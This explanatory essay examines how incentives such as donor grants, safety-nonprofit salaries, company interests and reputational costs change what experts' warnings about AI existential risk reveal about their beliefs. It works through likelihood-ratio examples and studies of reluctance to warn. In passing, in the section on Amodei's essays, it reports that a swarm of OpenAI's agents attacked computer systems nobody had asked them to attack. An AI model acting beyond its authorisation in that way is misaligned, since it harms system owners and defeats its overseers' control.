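# Incentives to voice concern about AI risk, and what they do to the evidence of expert belief

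## When does a stated belief stop being evidence?

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. In the scenario that worries people most, an AI system more capable than its makers pursues goals they did not intend, and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, such a loss of control would require systems with the necessary capabilities, a propensity to use them against human oversight, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Some experts consider extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

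Many of these people give a probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe, informally called P(doom). One speaker means extinction this century and another includes any permanent loss of control at any date, so the two can give different numbers while agreeing about what is likely to happen. But wording alone can hardly explain the spread of estimates in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), from 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to effectively zero for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks.

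The AI safety field consists of the researchers, nonprofits, company teams and funders whose work is to reduce severe risks from AI. It is small, with roughly 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, a little over half of them in technical research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish without ever leaving its institutions. Many of the people who know the arguments for AI risk best are therefore paid by organisations that exist because someone found those arguments convincing. People who build AI for a living have the opposite incentive, and some people have both, since the leading AI companies run their own safety teams.

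Outsiders rely on these experts because they have little other evidence. Insurers can price flood cover using decades of flood records, but there is no record of AI catastrophes on this scale. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma": capabilities grow quickly while evidence about the risks arrives slowly, and both acting early and waiting can do damage. Nor can anyone choose experts by their track record on these risks. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts on questions that have resolved, but those questions were about other subjects, and a correct forecast of extinction could never be scored because nobody would survive to do it.

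In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Newspapers soon questioned whether the executives wanted publicity, or regulation that would suit their own companies. The suspicion is that the executives would have signed whether or not they believed the statement. If so, their signatures are not evidence of what they believe.

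### From words to belief, from belief to fact

A listener who draws a conclusion about AI from an expert's warning makes two inferences, first from what the expert says to what the expert believes, and then from that belief to what is true. Lawyers have long had to distinguish the two. In *Triangulating Hearsay*, the law professor Laurence Tribe (1974) drew them as two sides of a triangle, with the statement and the fact at the lower corners and the speaker's belief at the top. He used the triangle to explain why courts distrust reports of what people said outside the courtroom, where nobody could cross-examine them. The inference from statement to belief can fail because the speaker was ambiguous or insincere, and the inference from belief to fact can fail because the speaker's memory or perception was faulty.

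In Tribe's example, the US government planned a nuclear test at Amchitka, Alaska, in 1971, despite the strong disapproval of the state's governor. James Schlesinger, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that he was taking his wife and daughters to the site. This looks like good evidence that he thought the test was safe, since a man who expected disaster would hardly bring his children. But Tribe pointed out that Schlesinger apparently wanted to dispel public fears, so the trip may not have reflected what he really thought. Even if he sincerely believed the test was safe, he could still have misread the data or forgotten some of it, and taken his family into danger in good faith. Taking a personal risk on a belief can at best strengthen the evidence that someone holds it, without making the belief better evidence of the facts.

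Arguments about AI experts' motives tend to confuse whether experts believe what they say with whether their beliefs are true. The objection "They say it for the money" questions their sincerity. But "They know how to train neural networks, which is a different thing from knowing how civilisations end" is an objection to the accuracy of their beliefs, and it would stand even if every expert were sincere. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, which also bears on accuracy rather than sincerity.

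### Four ways the chain fails

Preference falsification means misrepresenting one's views in public because of perceived social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term for preferences, but people also misrepresent their beliefs this way. For example, an engineer at an AI company might privately put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, but call the subject science fiction on a conference panel with her manager in the audience. If she worked at a nonprofit whose donors expect alarm, she might instead claim a one in ten chance while privately dismissing the risk.

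If enough people behave like Nadia, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately doubt a view but wrongly think that most of the others hold it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, contains weak evidence of something like this. The interviewer met more opposition to the field's standard views than expected, and judged the field more split than an outsider might infer. To establish pluralistic ignorance, someone would have to ask members what they think their colleagues believe, and compare the answers with what those colleagues do believe.

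Motivated belief is sincere, but the person holds it partly because they benefit from believing it. Owen, also invented, joined a safety nonprofit thinking the risk was about 2%. Five years later his pay, his friendships and his sense of doing important work all depend on the danger being real, and his estimate is 20%. But it might have risen the same way if the danger were not real. Some of the rise may also be honest learning, since he has spent five years on the arguments, and he cannot tell by introspection how much. The same is true of an engineer whose shares in an AI company have made her rich and who finds the case for worry unconvincing.

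Selection can make a group's views differ from the wider population's without changing anyone's mind, through who enters the field, whom employers hire and funders support, or who answers the question. Suppose Petra has put the risk at 15% since graduate school, and no reward has ever changed her estimate. An institute that wants people who find the work urgent hires her, while her equally able classmate, who puts the risk at 0.1%, goes into protein design. A journalist who polls the institute will hear from twenty people like Petra. Each reports her own view accurately, but the tally is a poor guide to what people with that training think. Surveys have the same problem when the people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't, which is called non-response bias. A researcher who considers AI risk silly may delete the invitation, and so may one who is worried but wary of her employer.

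Deference, the most innocent of the four, means adopting a view because people you trust hold it. Many statements may therefore rest on few independent judgements. Ravi, a chip designer, has never worked through the case for or against AI catastrophe, and puts the chance at 10% because three people he respects say about 10%. This is reasonable, and most people form their opinions about vaccines or bridges the same way. But counting Ravi's estimate as a fourth opinion double-counts the views he relied on, and the three people he respects may also have deferred to each other.

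Nadia is the only one of these researchers who says something she does not believe. An anonymous ballot might bring out her real opinion, but it would not change Owen's, Petra's or Ravi's answers. Critics therefore cannot show that anyone is lying just by showing that voicing alarm attracts money, while defenders who vouch for their colleagues' sincerity answer only the charge of preference falsification.

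### What an incentive does to the arithmetic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main views on when a hearer may believe a speaker. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that the hearer may believe the speaker by default, unless the hearer has a "defeater", something that indicates the statement is false or unlikely to be true. In one of the entry's examples, a friend says he has a new puppy, which the hearer can check, and over the years the hearer learns how reliable the friend is about puppies. Nobody can build up such a record on claims about extinction, so a strict reductionist will struggle to accept an expert's warning or reassurance. A non-reductionist can accept either until a defeater turns up. An incentive to make the statement is the obvious candidate,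 but it is a defeater only if it changes how often people say the thing without believing it, or how often they believe it without good grounds.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a statement should change a listener's view of what the speaker believes. It is how many times more probable the statement is if the speaker holds the belief than if the speaker does not. Suppose, for simplicity, that every researcher is either concerned about AI or unconcerned, and publicly professes one or the other. Suppose also that, without incentives, 90% of the concerned voice concern, and so do 10% of the unconcerned, out of politeness or confusion. The likelihood ratio of voiced concern is then 90/10, or 9. By Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so a listener who starts at even odds ends at 9 to 1, which is 90% confidence that the speaker is concerned.

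Suppose now that voicing alarm brings grants and invitations, so that 98% of the concerned voice concern and 50% of the unconcerned do too. The ratio falls to 98/50, or about 2, and the same listener becomes only 66% confident that the speaker is concerned. The rewards weaken expert warnings as evidence, as sceptics say, but they make statements of unconcern much stronger evidence. Only 2% of the concerned now profess unconcern, against 50% of the unconcerned, so a profession of unconcern is 25-to-1 evidence that the speaker is sincere, up from 9 to 1. Political scientists know this effect from the study of advisers. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998), which builds on a 1985 model by Calvert, argues that when a biased adviser makes an unexpected recommendation, a leader learns something that a neutral adviser could not have conveyed.

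This symmetry holds whatever the numbers are. In a blog post, *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that anyone who expects a car advert to raise their opinion of the car is biased. Information should not shift an estimate in a predictable direction on average, so if seeing the advert raises your opinion of the car, not seeing it must lower it. In the example, half of all researchers are concerned, and 74% voice concern when there is an incentive to do so. A listener should then put the chance that a researcher is concerned at 66% if the researcher voices concern and about 4% if not. The weighted average is 50%, the listener's starting estimate.

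Now suppose the incentive is reversed, and voicing concern loses people promotions or their reputation for seriousness, so that only 40% of the concerned and 2% of the unconcerned do it. Voiced concern then has a likelihood ratio of 20, which makes it stronger evidence than it was with no incentives. It moves a listener from even odds to 95% confidence that the speaker is concerned, while reassurance becomes weak evidence that a speaker is unconcerned.

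| | Concerned who voice concern | Unconcerned who voice concern | Ratio for voiced concern | Ratio for stated unconcern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 90% | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| Alarm pays | 98% | 50% | about 2 | 25 |
| Alarm costs | 40% | 2% | 20 | about 1.6 |

A show of hands misleads in a different way, because incentives change how many people raise their hands. If half of researchers are privately concerned, 50% raise their hands when there is no incentive, 74% when voicing concern is rewarded and 21% when it is penalized. Newspapers could therefore describe the profession as divided, alarmed or complacent when its private opinions were the same in each case.

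These ratios are for whether a researcher believes there is a danger, and a separate ratio is needed for whether the danger is real. Suppose that 70% of researchers would be concerned if the danger were real, and 40% if it were not. Then even a listener who knew for certain that one researcher was concerned would have a ratio of only 70/40, or 1.75, for the danger. Motivated belief lowers this ratio, because people like Owen raise the 40%. Deference matters when the listener combines the beliefs of several researchers. If ten researchers had each worked through the question separately and all become concerned, their joint ratio would be 1.75 to the tenth power, or about 270. If all ten had instead taken their concern from the same colleague, as Ravi did, their joint ratio would be only 1.75.

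The percentages in the table are all invented, and real listeners have to work out which row applies to them. Someone who thinks speakers are rewarded for voicing alarm, when they are in fact penalized, will treat a warning with a ratio of 20 as if its ratio were 2, and will be 66% confident that the speaker is concerned instead of 95%. Someone who thinks voicing alarm takes courage, when in fact it brings grants, will make the opposite error by the same margin. "They have an incentive to say that" therefore doesn't justify a discount until the listener knows which way the incentive points, and roughly how many unconcerned people it leads to voice concern and how many concerned people it keeps quiet.

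## Who gains by voicing alarm about AI?

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team and now teaches AI and invests in it, lists several alleged rewards for voicing alarm in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch. The letter tries to explain why some people who know the technology well warn that it could take over or drive humanity extinct, a danger Ng considers closer to science fiction than to science. He writes that companies that train large models have pushed governments to regulate their competitors heavily, including those that publish their models for anyone to use. Some entrepreneurs, he says, have used the supposed danger to excite investors, on the theory that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. In his account, alarm also brings publicity at little expense and lets a company or a politician pose as everyone's protector.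 New rules also create customers for businesses that help AI developers comply with them, and here Ng points to what he sees as a conflict of interest involving a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed California AI safety law.

All five give people a reason to sound alarmed whether or not they are. Ng also describes a slower process. He has watched people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, get some attention and praise, and grow more alarmist over time, until they keep going because they want to stay consistent with what they said before. Someone who has gone through this may well be sincere by the end, which makes it a case of motivated belief. But Ng names nobody, and some of these people may have grown more alarmed because of what they learned. Sceptics respond to applause too. For example, a researcher whose joke about killer robots goes down well at a developers' conference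 has a reason to make a sharper one next year.

Ng writes that the motives behind a particular person's actions are hard to guess, so in policy debates he sticks to what a rule would do, such as whether it would stifle open-source software. He also declares his own loyalties to the AI community and to open source. His letter lists motives that people could have, but he does not claim to know how often people act on them.

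### Grants

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups that, in his account, a few billionaires had paid to frighten the public. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported the charge and the research Sacks relied on, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. She has spent years mapping the organisations that warn about AI, including hundreds that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a small circle of donors in effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The donors include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of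 fraud. By her count they have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Moskovitz's organisation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave by far the most.

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83% of respondents in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, against 39% in the United States. This is weak evidence, since the two countries differ in many ways other than philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied with a better argument. He told Roytburg that most people who fear AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. If donors had created the public's distrust, one would expect people to worry about the same things as the donors. But this answers only the claim about public opinion. The grants go to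 researchers and advocates, and could affect what they say even without changing what the public thinks.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential and poses unprecedented risks, a view that leaders across the political spectrum share. Adelstein called the network more fragmented and less sinister than its critics claim, while Weiss-Blatt considers it a top-down movement. Both descriptions can be true of several hundred separate organisations that apply to the same handful of donors. Even if the groups never coordinate, their shared donors can matter to someone counting expert opinions, depending on how those donors choose whom to fund.

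The published totals vary with what they include. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's funding of AI safety research at $336 million, about a third of Weiss-Blatt's total for all the donors. The Bull Moose Project, a campaign group, gives a much larger number. It says that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. But Coefficient Giving also funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, so the network's total is a poor measure of how much people can gain by voicing alarm about AI. The $336 million comes closest to measuring what researchers can gain, but even that money pays for technical work that they can do without making any public statement about extinction.

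More money is probably on the way. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued in Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* that AI company employees made rich by stock-market listings will soon look for ways to spend their money on AI policy. Those donors will owe their fortunes to the success of AI companies, which complicates the idea of a doom lobby at war with the industry. Moskovitz and Tallinn already complicate that idea, because they were early investors in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in an article on the movement's critics. A donor in that position gains from warnings that lead to rules suiting Anthropic, but loses from warnings that persuade governments to shut the business down.

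### Pay

US charities have to disclose what they pay their leaders, so critics can also point to individual salaries as a motive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a much-debated example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit, has warned for about two decades that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. In an online dispute over who had the worse incentives, one participant put Yudkowsky's pay at $600,000 a year and his colleague Nate Soares's at $235,000. The participant argued that if the two men announced that the risk was very low, donations would stop and their experience would be worth little elsewhere.

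Yudkowsky's defenders replied that building AI pays better. The dispute had begun with an essay by the founders of Mechanize, an AI start-up, criticising Yudkowsky and Soares's book. One defender thought a Mechanize founder would probably become a billionaire if the company succeeded. Soares had been an engineer at Google and Microsoft and could return to industry. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offered up to $450,000 for a senior researcher. A researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses severe risks from the company's models, could start at $310,000 to $460,000 and probably receive about $500,000 more in shares. Preparedness researchers also work on safety, so an AI company would pay roughly twice what METR does for work on similar concerns. Some researchers who build the models receive packages worth several million dollars.

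These comparisons show that few people would choose AI safety as the quickest way to get rich. They do less to show that nobody has a financial reason to stay alarmed, because that depends on what each person would earn after a change of mind. An engineer might earn $300,000 a year at a safety nonprofit when she could earn $800,000 at an AI company. If money influenced her opinions at all, it would make her less worried about AI. A colleague on the policy team might also earn $300,000, but his next best job might pay $90,000, so he would lose $210,000 a year if he stopped believing in the danger. These figures are invented, but they fit an objection raised in the same dispute, that the sacrifice is real only for people whom AI companies would hire at a comparable level. The objector added that AI safety salaries are very high compared with those in almost any other quasi-academic research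 job.

At least one donor tried to remove the incentive. Yudkowsky wrote that he had received a one-off gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his MIRI salary, and that as he understood it, part of the purpose was to leave him free to change his mind. Such a gift protects against the fear of losing an income, but not against the loss of friends or reputation. Matthew Barnett, a founder of Mechanize, argued that people's social circles shape their views on AI far more than money does.

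Academics can also gain by criticising AI. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on conflicts of interest among philosophers, draws on Peter Königs's argument that professional incentives push philosophy towards criticism of AI. Critical papers are far more likely to be published than favourable ones, and grants go largely to people who can describe an ethical problem that needs study. The essay also suggests that academics resent a technology that undermines their coursework and may devalue their expertise. However, its examples are mostly about algorithmic bias, surveillance, lost skills and exploited workers. Philosophers can publish such criticism and win grants without mentioning human extinction, so these incentives explain a gloomy literature on AI better than they explain a high P(doom).

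### Companies that warn about their own products

*Philosophy's Alignment Problem* also mentions that AI companies fund research on existential risk, "maybe" because it makes the technology look powerful enough to change world history. This is Ng's point about investors, and it remains a conjecture. Executives have been more open about the advantage of looking responsible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits joined the company because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and considers it a large part of Anthropic's purpose. If the plan works, even companies that do not care about safety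 will adopt safe practices, because doing so is good for business. That may improve safety, but it makes adopting those practices weaker evidence of what a company's leaders believe.

Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or part of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. In two essays from 2026, he asks everyone to make more sacrifices of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), from 12 September, called on companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed evaluators with employee-like access inside each leading company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. On 30 November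 he followed it with an outline for legislation. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the legislation would require risk assessments and independent audits, let the government block dangerous training or releases, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulated industry shapes the rules to serve itself. He argued that compliance is a fixed cost, which a big laboratory selling one family of models can absorb but the many small companies making custom models cannot. Suppose that audits and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion, and half for a start-up with $40 million. Large companies in any industry can therefore rationally favour a costly rule if it burdens their smaller rivals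 more. Sacks has interests here too, since he invests in technology companies and has launched his own political fund to campaign on AI.

The argument fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Audits would burden small developers most, if the law applied to them. The 60-to-90-day wait would mainly restrict frontier companies, including Anthropic, which have the most to gain from using each model to build the next. A leading company can still benefit from a rule that slows everyone, because its rivals find it harder to catch up. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

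His competitors' agreement doesn't settle much either. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). If the plan had been a trick to help Anthropic against OpenAI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would have had little reason to support it. But all four companies would gain from rules that kept newcomers out, so either sincere worry or that shared interest could explain the quick agreement. Eleven weeks later, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, so the companies had received any goodwill the statements earned without yet having to obey any of the rules.

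The timing has also drawn suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to go public. He allowed that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but added, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic sold about $81 billion worth, and the first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale raised about eighty times what Weiss-Blatt's donors have spent in total on existential risk from AI.

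Anthropic's value clearly survived its chief executive's warnings, but it is much harder to say whether it benefited from them. The September essay appeared while the company was preparing to list, but Amodei published his second essay eleven days after the listing, so he did not need it to sell the shares. He also confirmed that the company had postponed releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks, which it would be unlikely to do purely for publicity. The pitch that Karpf describes was about the size of the market and did not require investors to believe that AI might kill them.

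### The "AI timelines scam"

People who worry about AI were debating these suspicions well before $81 billion was at stake. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in *The AI Timelines Scam* that several pressures made timelines, the forecasts of when AI will match people across most kinds of intellectual work, too short. One was that people put almost all their effort into problems that might be urgent, at the expense of distant ones, which gives anyone seeking effort and money a reason to say that AI is close. She also thought that AI researchers' complaints on Twitter about the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had criticised deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, distorted the public story in favour of short timelines. She objected to keeping discussions of AI strategy private, because outsiders then couldn't check the reasons for urgency. She cited a survey as a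 sign of how far the distortion had spread. By one reader's summary, it found that 73% of technology executives expected runaway AI progress within ten years.

Her argument was about when powerful AI will arrive, and a person can expect it soon without expecting it to be dangerous. But the argument easily extends to alarm, because a danger twenty years away attracts fewer donations than one five years away.

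The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected in the comments to the word "scam" for what might be honest reports of unconsciously biased reasoning. Taylor answered that she did not know how conscious Bernie Madoff was of lying, but that he had run a pyramid scheme either way. Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about timelines. But he said that most people he knew who expected AI soon were at nonprofits, and many of Taylor's targets were professors, so industry's biases did not explain their views. His later essay *Against Lie Inflation* argues that "lie" should mean a statement the speaker knows to be false.

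Another commenter argued that nonprofits and academics have even more reason than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous, because universities and think tanks sell advice. In her view, describing a technology as full of great opportunities and great risks helps advertise the people who offer to guide everyone through it. She added that the opportunities and risks might still be real.

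Alexander objected mainly to Taylor's method. He compared it to calling the Democratic Party a scam and listing reasons people might be biased towards it, such as family loyalty and campaign advertising, without asking whether similar biases favoured the Republicans. He thought Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay alleging a bias towards long timelines. A list of biases that anyone could compile whichever way the net bias ran has a likelihood ratio of 1 (see the previous section), so it should change nobody's mind. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

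Taylor replied that she could not have made the opposite essay equally compelling without lying. Courts hear one-sided cases all the time, she said, and some turn out to be stronger than others. This is a fair defence of publishing a one-sided case, but a reader who wants to know the direction of the net bias still needs to hear the other side. A commenter in the same discussion gave part of it, pointing out that long timelines were then the dominant and more respectable view, and that researchers who had lived through earlier collapses in AI funding were afraid of looking like part of another bubble. So someone could have written the opposite essay, though not necessarily one as strong as Taylor's.

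Six years later, one of the participants returned to the thread and admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic effects. The participant wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019, "whatever their incentives", had been directionally correct that most others underrated it, although they had made some bad arguments and "AGI" may have been the wrong name for what was coming. The pressures Taylor described may have been as strong as she thought, but a reader who dismissed talk of rapid progress because of them would still have been badly surprised.

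### Did the money change what anyone said?

The grants, the salaries and the share sale are documented, but the claim that they changed what anyone said is an inference, based mostly on the fact that they could have. A better test is to look at what people said before they could make money by voicing alarm, which is possible for a few who have been writing in public long enough.

Yudkowsky says he has changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 its main funder was paying for a headlong attempt to build advanced AI, so Yudkowsky cannot have been trying to please that donor when he told them that making it safe might be a separate problem. In the early 2020s he declared that technical safety research would not be finished in time, and turned the institute towards warning the public. Both changes were towards greater alarm, so they don't show whether his donors would have accepted a change towards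 reassurance. On the other side, Barnett says he was publicly sceptical about AI risk from at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company that would profit from such views.

Amodei's history is harder to interpret. He was working on the risks of AI by 2016, long before Anthropic existed. But in 2023 he thought slowing down made little sense, and he came to support it in 2026, when his company was ahead. He attributes the change to faster progress and the incident with OpenAI's agents. A critic can attribute it to Anthropic's position in the market. These developments all came at around the same time, so we can't tell from the timing which explanation is right.

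Where a record of people's earlier views exists, their concern often came before the reward. They probably didn't adopt their views for the money, though it may have helped sustain those views, and they may have received it because they already held them. Such records are unusual. Many people now working in AI safety presumably joined when grants were already available, and have no earlier, unpaid opinion on record to compare with their current one.

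## What does it cost to voice alarm about AI?

Before there was money in AI safety, people who warned about the dangers had little to gain and some standing to lose. Anyone who warns of an unlikely disaster will probably look wrong. Suppose a researcher says in an interview that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 is 5%. If her estimate is right, there is a 95% chance that no catastrophe happens by then and her colleagues remember her as the one who panicked. The warning may still be worth giving, since a 5% chance of something that bad justifies a lot of preparation, but she alone risks her reputation for a benefit that everyone shares.

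### Would people rather keep quiet?

In *Crying wolf* (2024), Caviola, Coleman and colleagues ran ten studies with 5,342 participants to test whether people hold back warnings for this reason. In one experiment, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who saw a 5% chance of a dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Without the vaccine the virus would kill millions, but if it never appeared the money would be wasted. Half the participants read that their warning would carry their name, and half that they would stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, the named group rated their likelihood of warning at 4.56 on average, against 5.25 for the anonymous group. The named group also worried more about blame, at 4.12 against 2.90.

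Another experiment varied the odds of disaster to test whether people simply dislike publicity. Its 539 participants imagined either a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people or one with a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected deaths are almost equal, at 1 million and 990,000, but someone who warns of the unlikely storm will look wrong 99 times out of 100, compared with once for the likely storm. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously when the storm was unlikely (3.67 against 3.24). Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity with either storm.

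In the study closest to this subject, 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences imagined warning the public and the government about two AI risks. One was unlikely but severe, the other was likely but only moderately severe, and both were equally important to prepare for. The researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of the unlikely, severe risk (3.56 versus 2.96).

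Their worry seems justified. Caviola and colleagues found that people judge a warning less justifiable when the danger doesn't materialise, even if the warner had good reasons at the time. The researchers found this outcome bias even among judges and lawyers, who assess other people's decisions for a living. People blamed warners a little less for a false alarm if they had said how probable they thought the danger was.

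Participants were also much more willing to warn of an unlikely disaster if others had already done so, because they would share any blame. In a simulation, the people who were most worried, or who cared least about their reputations, spoke up early, which made it easier for the next most worried to follow, until many were speaking. So when a famous scientist's warning prompts fifty others to speak up, some of them may have held the same view for years.

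Participants were randomly assigned to be anonymous or named, so the gap between 4.56 and 5.25 is good evidence that attaching a name makes people less willing to say they would warn. It is weaker evidence of what they would do, especially if they were real researchers, because the viruses and storms were imaginary. A real expert has a manager and a career to think about, but may also feel a duty that an online participant does not. Even the named participants were, on average, slightly more inclined to warn than not. The AI researchers' ratings of their fear of criticism don't show how often it had kept them quiet.

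The virus experiment also left out the main reward for speaking under one's own name. Both groups read that decision-makers would take their warnings seriously, but outside the experiment a well-known name gets a warning heard, and invitations and grants go to people who can be identified. The experiment therefore measured a downside of being named without the matching benefit, and can't show which is larger.

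If the finding carries over to AI, it should deter moderately worried people more than very worried ones from speaking up. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% expects to look foolish for raising the alarm, while one who puts it at 90% expects events to prove her right. Moderately worried people may therefore say too little in public, making the worried side look more extreme than it is.

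### The reputation trap

In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price was planning the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the donors on Weiss-Blatt's map. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), Price recalls telling Rees that some of the subjects they had in mind seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that was why the project mattered. The founders decided to use Cambridge's good reputation to offset the subjects' bad one. Some of the money and prestige that now reward people for voicing alarm therefore began as an attempt to counter the reputational penalty for doing so.

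Price calls the penalty a "reputation trap". Scientists regard a subject as disreputable, so anyone who examines it with an open mind loses standing. Respectable researchers stay away, and the lack of respectable research then seems to confirm that the subject deserves its reputation. Price accepts that such barriers usually serve science well, because most fringe ideas are wrong and good ones tend to win in the end. He objects to them when a delay would be disastrous, because ignoring a real danger could lead to millions of deaths, while investigating an imaginary one wastes some time and money.

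Price's main example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can release useful energy at around room temperature. Most physicists dismissed it after other laboratories failed to reproduce the results two chemists announced in 1989. In 2015 Price was hopeful about a reactor built by Andrea Rossi, an engineer from Bologna, and had bet a physicist friend a dinner on it. Rossi's backers then refused to pay an $89 million success fee, and he sued them and settled. After watching a demonstration in Stockholm in 2017, Price was not confident that Rossi had what he claimed.

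Price's argument can hold even if Rossi was wrong, because a long shot can be worth checking and still fail. But the episode makes ridicule look less irrational than he suggests, since scientists who ignored the reactor because of its reputation avoided some wasted effort. Price acknowledges that far more fringe proposals have failed than succeeded. Ridicule from colleagues helps explain why few people repeat a warning, but it isn't evidence that the warning is true.

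Price says he suffered a small setback himself. A science journalist proposed his cold fusion essay for an annual anthology, but a physicist on the committee vetoed it. A sceptical response on the blog Why Evolution Is True, *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), pointed out that he was a philosopher, not a physicist, and named a funder in its headline. Evidently, people who take an unpopular danger seriously can lose standing and face questions about their funding at the same time.

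### Ashamed to look scared

Some people keep quiet about a danger because they don't want to seem frightened. Yudkowsky argued that AI would have no "fire alarm", meaning no event that would make it socially acceptable for everyone to be afraid at once. He cited a 1968 experiment in which people in groups tended to stay in a room filling with smoke, while people who were alone reported it.

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, examines what she calls the "fear shame hypothesis" at length in her essay "Beyond fire alarms". The hypothesis is that people expect others to think less of them for being afraid, so they act less cautiously in public than they otherwise would. During the pandemic, Grace found it embarrassing to wear a heavy-duty respirator where nobody else wore one, even when it caused her no discomfort.

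But Grace doubts that people need an alarm to escape the shame. In her account, someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person sniffs and agrees, and a third gets up to look. Each sees how the last remark was received before showing a little more concern. Concern about a technology can build the same way over years. A researcher who would never start by talking about extinction might mention misuse of image recognition, and go further next time if nobody laughs. Ng described a similar progression in the letter discussed earlier, but thought people were becoming more alarmist for applause. On Grace's account, they may have been just as worried at the start. An observer who sees only the public remarks can't tell which explanation is right.

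Grace also notes that many people voice their fears freely. She suggests that once a few people have left the building, those in the car park and those still inside become rival groups, each able to give or withhold approval. Someone in the car park who now thinks the smoke was steam will find it awkward to say so. This fits AI well, since a student in a sceptical university department may feel silly for mentioning extinction, while her friend at a safety institute may feel disloyal for doubting it.

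She also considers other explanations for the smoke experiment. People in a group may have good reason to be calmer, because they can draw on one another's judgement. Or walking out may be embarrassing because it invites others to follow, and they might not. She guesses, without much confidence, that the pressure against showing fear is somewhat stronger overall than the pressure to show it.

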